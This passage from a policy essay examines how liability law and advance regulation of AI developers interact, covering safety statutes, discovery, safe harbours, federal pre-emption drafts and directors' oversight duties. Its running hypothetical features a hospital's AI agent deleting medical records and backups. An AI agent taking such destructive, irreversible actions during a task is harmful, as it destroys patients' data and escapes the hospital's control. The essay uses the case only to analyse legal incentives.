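An agreement on AI would be harder to reach. Tran asks why taxpayers should cover the risks of private companies whose products may not benefit the public as vaccines do. Countries that see AI as an arms race also have little wish to share its costs, so Tran doesn't propose a particular scheme. A fund could also weaken deterrence. Trout criticises the American oil spill fund because its main income is a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays at the same rate as a careless one. He thinks such funds make sense only alongside strict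 regulation.

### Which of these are still liability?

Since liability concerns harm that has already occurred, several of these proposals are no longer liability, or are only partly so.

| Proposal | What makes the developer pay | What kind of rule it is |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | A smaller accident | Liability, though most of the money is for harm that never happened |
| Compulsory insurance | Training or releasing an advanced system | An advance duty to buy cover, which then pays for liability |
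| Nuclear model | Operating at all, then an accident at any company in the scheme | Capped liability combined with an advance duty |
| Deposit | Deploying without a certificate | An advance duty with a financial penalty |
| International fund | Whatever the treaty says | Compensation, possibly from countries or companies that did nothing wrong |

Tan calls his deposit "private liability", but it works like a licence. A regulator could get much the same result by forbidding uncertified deployment and setting a very large fine, but the deposit also guarantees the money is there. Insurance also comes close to licensing if a developer can't train a model until an insurer agrees to cover it. The insurer may act as a forum, since it can question the developer and refuse a policy, but its first duty is to its owners, not the public.

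Weil's main argument for liability was that a legislature doesn't have to agree on how dangerous AI is, because developers pay only for the harm they do. That still holds for the hospital's lost records. But when a disaster would be too large to pay for, someone has to judge the danger beforehand, whether that is a jury putting a figure on *N*, an insurer setting a premium, or a certifier deciding whether the system is safe enough.

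## How does each framework change the other when both apply?

Before the hospital bought the agent, the agent's developer had to decide how much to test it, what to log and what to publish. Regulators may require some of the resulting records, and the patient's lawyers will ask for all of them. Rules about records therefore affect what happens in court, and developers change what they write down because they might be sued.

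### Breaking a safety rule, and obeying one

When a company breaks a safety statute, American courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that this applies only if the legislature designed the statute to protect victims from the sort of harm that occurred. If a state required AI agents to ask for confirmation before deleting medical records, and a developer left that step out, an injured patient would no longer have to persuade a jury that a careful developer would have included it, but she would still have to show that its absence led to her injury.

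A breach of California's or Illinois's frontier law would help her less, because legislators wrote those laws to prevent catastrophes rather than harms like one hospital's loss of records. Victims have an easier case in the European Union, where courts presume a product is defective if it broke a relevant mandatory safety rule.

Letting plaintiffs use a breach as evidence also gives developers more reason to follow the rule. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation. If someone is suing for $5 million, and proof of a violation raises their chance of winning from 30% to 70%, the violation costs the developer another $2 million on average. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this extra pressure is especially useful when regulators would struggle to check compliance.

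Obeying a rule gives a developer only limited protection from liability. Unless a legislature has decided otherwise, courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be careless, and so can a developer who obeys an AI statute, because the statute will leave out most of the ways an agent can go wrong.

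Colorado has written the principle into law. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which mostly takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. Developers must give their customers a description of each system's intended uses, known limitations and risks. Doing so is "not a defense" to a claim under any other law, and victims keep their existing rights, including product liability claims. (The hospital's agent would fall outside the act, because it tidied files and made no decisions about patients.)

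### How a safety framework could become the standard

Suppose a developer promises in its published safety framework to test every new agent on realistic copies of customers' files before release. It skips the tests to meet a deadline, and the agent deletes the backups. California's attorney general could seek a fine for the broken promise. The patient couldn't sue over the promise itself, but her lawyers could show it to the jury as evidence that the developer had identified the precaution and thought it worth taking.

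A company's own rules don't usually settle what the law requires, partly because courts don't want to punish companies for setting stricter rules than their competitors. Industry practice matters more. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. CSIS lists safety frameworks among four measures that recur in American state bills and international rules. If most developers promise to test agents on realistic files, an expert witness can call this standard practice and ask why the defendant didn't do it.

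Vague wording may protect a developer less than its lawyers hope, because the developer could still have to explain why it did less than its rivals clearly promised. But if every developer uses vague wording, a court will learn almost nothing from the frameworks about what careful companies do.

### What lawsuits bring to light

Once an American lawsuit survives early attempts to dismiss it, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. Requests must be proportionate to the case, and some material, such as advice from lawyers, is exempt. Even so, the patient could learn far more from discovery than Illinois officials would from the "short and plain statement" in an incident report.

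Tobacco is the classic example of lawsuits exposing information that no regulator had been able to make companies reveal. Congress gave the FDA no authority over cigarettes until 2009, but in the 1990s Minnesota sued the tobacco companies and obtained more than 30 million pages of their internal documents. The 1998 settlement required the companies to make the documents public, so researchers and governments could read what the companies' own scientists had known about addiction and cancer.

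Courts have begun to do something similar with AI. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. Parents whose children died after talking to a chatbot could ask for relevant logs in the same way.

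However, lawsuits give an incomplete account. Judges often let companies keep the documents they hand over confidential, and lawyers look only for documents that help with the claim they are arguing. Lawyers find more when a regulator has already required the company to keep logs.

Published accounts can also help a claimant start a lawsuit. She needs enough facts to make her allegations plausible before she can demand any documents. From 2028, Illinois's audit reports could supply some of those facts. Its incident reports are confidential, so they won't supply any unless a court orders the developer to produce them.

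### Why a developer might prefer not to test

Ramakrishnan worried that liability might lead a developer to avoid tests whose results could later count against it. A small example with invented numbers shows when avoiding them would benefit the developer.

- An agent has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that makes it delete backups. A $100,000 test would certainly find the flaw, and repairing it would cost $1 million.
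- A flawed agent has a 50% chance of causing a $5 million accident.
- If the developer never ran the test, the victims have a 20% chance of proving negligence. If it found the flaw and released the agent anyway, they have a 90% chance.

Without the test, the developer expects to pay

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $5 million = $100,000

With the test, the developer pays $100,000 and has a 20% chance of needing the $1 million repair, for an expected total of $300,000. It would make the repair if the test found the flaw, because releasing an agent with a known flaw would cost it 0.5 × 0.9 × $5 million = $2.25 million on average. Skipping the test therefore saves the developer $200,000 on average. But society is better off with the test, which replaces an expected loss of $500,000 with an expected cost of $300,000.

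The table shows what happens to the same developer under other rules.

| Rule | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $100,000 | $300,000, including repair | Skips the test |
| Negligence, but victims can't use test results in court | $100,000 | $200,000, because it wouldn't repair the flaw | Skips the test |
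| The law requires the test, and skipping it raises the victims' chance of winning to 70% | $350,000 | $300,000, including repair | Tests and repairs |
| Strict liability | $500,000 | $300,000, including repair | Tests and repairs |

Keeping test results out of court doesn't solve the problem in this example. The developer still has no reason to test, and if it did find the flaw, it would release the agent anyway because it would expect lawsuits to cost less than the repair. A duty to test works because the missing test becomes evidence against the developer. Strict liability also works if the developer can pay the award and the test results don't make it much larger.

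Real developers have other reasons to test, such as wanting a product that works. In the example, a developer facing ordinary negligence would test without being told to if the victims of an untested agent had more than a 60% chance of winning their case. The danger is greatest where ignorance is a good defence, as it often is for behaviour nobody has seen before.

Logs raise the same problem. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant records it already has. But if it loses electronic records, a judge in an American federal court can't tell the jury to assume they were damaging unless the company meant to keep them from the other side. A developer that never switched logging on hasn't destroyed any records. Unless a statute or a court adopts something like Yao's proposal to count poor record-keeping as a defect, only a duty imposed in advance will reliably make a developer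 keep logs.

### Protected reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood the approach instructions. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

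America's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded in 1976 by funding a confidential reporting system. Pilots and other staff send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. When the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it normally waives the fine or suspension if she reported the incident within ten days. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

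AI developers could report near misses such as the intrusions of 2026 to a similar body. It would help to limit the protection as the FAA does, by waiving only the regulator's own penalty. Injured passengers can still sue, so airlines still have a reason to correct what they find. The second row of the table above shows what can go wrong when the law also protects a company from lawsuits by its victims.

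American law also separates explanations from evidence in crash investigations. Victims suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, which includes its conclusions about the cause, but they can use facts that its investigators gathered. A similar rule for the hospital case would let engineers tell investigators frankly why they thought the agent had failed, while the patient could still get the agent's logs. The law already generally bars claimants from using a later repair to prove earlier negligence, so the developer could add a confirmation request the morning after the accident without strengthening the patient's case.

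Protected reports are harder to make work in AI than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name from a report usually hides who made the mistake. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so readers might identify the company from the description of its model. Pilots also have a personal interest in preventing the next crash, because they could be on the plane.

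### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it has met stated standards. The legislature limits victims' claims, or the state's power to punish, in the hope that companies will take better precautions.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered a modest version. Developers of high-risk systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. If they met the act's documentation and reporting requirements, a court would presume they had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The presumption applied only in the attorney general's cases, so it would not have stopped a victim's own lawsuit.

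No court ever used the presumption. Governor Jared Polis and other leaders called for changes as soon as the act became law (Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*), and the legislature delayed it until 30 June 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged the act, the attorney general confirmed he would not enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May.

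According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, and with it the presumption. Developers now have lighter duties and less protection. If an automated decision breaks existing discrimination law, a court will divide the fault between the developer and the company that used the system. The developer is responsible only if its customer used the system as the developer intended or advertised, and neither company can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. One small safe harbour remains, since until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if correction is possible.

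Two other American proposals would have protected developers from victims, too.

| | What the developer must do | What it gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | Document high-risk systems and report known risks of discrimination | A presumption of reasonable care in the attorney general's cases | Replaced before it took effect |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Get its model certified by a private body that the state has approved | A defence against claims for injury and property damage | Did not pass in 2025 |
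| The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis (2025) | Publish technical details and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and disclose known failures | Immunity from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use the system for their clients, unless the developer was reckless or dishonest | Not law |

If the patient had got the wrong drug because her doctor followed an AI system's advice, Colorado's presumption would have made no difference to her lawsuit. The original SB 813 would have given the developer a defence if its model was certified. Under the RISE Act, she could sue only the doctor, who would have to explain why he relied on the system.

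The argument for safe harbours is strongest where courts are slow and unpredictable. A safe harbour gives a developer a written standard to meet, so it doesn't have to wait years for a jury to decide what was reasonable. It also gives the developer a reason to admit inspectors and keep good records, which could offset the temptation to stay ignorant. SB 813 came close to Dean Ball's plan for private certifiers, and his complaint about erratic jury awards applies here.

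Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that a legislature may make this trade but urge caution. A court can judge each accident on its facts, including facts about technology that didn't exist when officials wrote the standard. They also think companies would find it harder to influence many courts in different states than one regulator. There is also an economic objection to a complete safe harbour, which is that it removes the fear of lawsuits. Shavell's combined policy could use a modest standard because that fear led the more dangerous firms to exceed it.

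Developers should get more protection for meeting a better standard. Nobody can yet write a test that reliably predicts how an agent will behave in a hospital, so a presumption that a victim can rebut is easier to defend than immunity. The RISE Act would give developers the most protection of the three while requiring the least from them, mainly disclosure. It would also leave the doctor or the patient to bear the losses from unforeseen failures, although the developer is better placed than either to prevent the next one.

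### When federal law displaces the states

Most American rules for AI developers come from state law, and so do most of the claims that the patient could bring. Congress could override (pre-empt) the states' advance duties, claims under state law, or both. It could also set a minimum and let states add to it.

According to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), negotiators were discussing a bill in September 2026 that would create a "duty of care". Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. States would no longer be able to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons.

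Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The draft would override laws that govern frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois (Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). State laws on child safety and civil rights would survive (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability", a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and criticises in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

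| | Senate draft, September 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main advance duty | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Have outside evaluators check models |
| Blocking a model | The government blocks it, and the developer can challenge this in court | The Commerce Department must first persuade a federal court |
| State safety laws | Displaced for certain risks | Displaced on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |
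| State lawsuits for damages | Unclear | Preserved, according to Anthropic |
| State orders to suspend a model | Unclear | Barred if the reason is catastrophic risk |

The most important uncertainty about the Senate draft is what "laws" means. Stan (2026) notes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators had published no text by 14 September. If the word covered only statutes, victims could still sue for negligence and perhaps cite the new duty of care. If it also covered judge-made law, a federal duty that only the government could enforce might replace victims' claims.

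Cimino defends pre-emption by pointing to federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. The Supreme Court has treated lawsuits differently in those two fields. In 1984 it let a jury award punitive damages against a nuclear company under state law, although states could not regulate nuclear safety themselves. In 2008 it held that patients generally can't bring state-law claims over the design of a medical device that has passed the FDA's strictest review, because a successful claim would impose a state "requirement" that differed from the federal one. If an AI pre-emption clause used similar wording and didn't expressly preserve lawsuits, it could block victims' state-law claims.

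A bill can weaken lawsuits even if it preserves the right to sue. If Congress replaced Illinois's audit with a less demanding one, victims would have less evidence to use in court. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. According to Hashim, the Commerce Department could never set standards for them, so improving the system would take another act of Congress.

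The draft also limits what a court can do before a catastrophe. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. Courts could still award damages, but the power to stop a model matters more for disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Cimino accepts that the threshold must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and says Anthropic will revise its language on pre-emption.

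House members had already tried to combine federal duties with limits on state law in a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required transparency, incident reports and outside verification, and restricted state laws on model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought it the best federal framework proposed so far, but worse than nothing because of its limits on state law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward the resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Trahan's later CLAIM Act draft would make developers easier to sue, so she evidently sees duties and lawsuits as complements.

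Some proposals avoid the conflict. Ball's *Be It Enacted*, published in Hyperdimensional, would leave existing liability law in place, at least for the next few years, and add a federal transparency requirement for frontier developers. Ball sees no need for new laws on "accountability", which he calls a euphemism for liability. But his transparency requirement would be a new duty that applies before harm occurs, which lawsuits alone wouldn't create. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding federal standards that states could exceed. This approach would preserve the most evidence for victims, but developers would have to follow several sets of rules.

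The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said a committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### Directors who fail to watch

Under company law, directors can be liable for failure of oversight in itself. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system for reporting the company's most serious risks to them. They can be personally liable if they never set one up, or if they knowingly ignore the warnings they receive through it. Shareholders bring the claim on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

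The leading modern case arose from a 2015 listeria outbreak in which three people died, and which investigators traced to the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. Its directors argued that the company had complied with food-safety rules and that managers had handled the inspections. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case against them proceed, because the shareholders had alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Complying with the regulator's rules did not show that the board itself was monitoring food safety. Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

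Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, argues that victims' lawsuits can shape what directors must do about AI. Courts have given almost no specific guidance on this. If courts begin to find developers negligent for releasing agents without realistic tests, a board that never asks about testing will find it harder to argue that it was monitoring the right risks.

Advance duties also give directors information they can't easily deny having received. California requires large developers to share whistleblower reports with their directors every quarter, and under the White House Accord, a board committee receives the auditors' findings. If a report warns that an agent deletes backups and the board does nothing, shareholders will have a document showing what the directors knew.

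Directors can't escape liability by avoiding such reports, because they can also be liable for having no system for reporting problems to them. The oversight duty is therefore a useful but weak counterweight to a developer's temptation not to test. Shareholders have to prove bad faith, which goes well beyond carelessness, and a loss to the company, and courts dismiss most of these claims. A single hospital accident would barely affect a frontier developer's finances, and the patient would receive nothing from the case.
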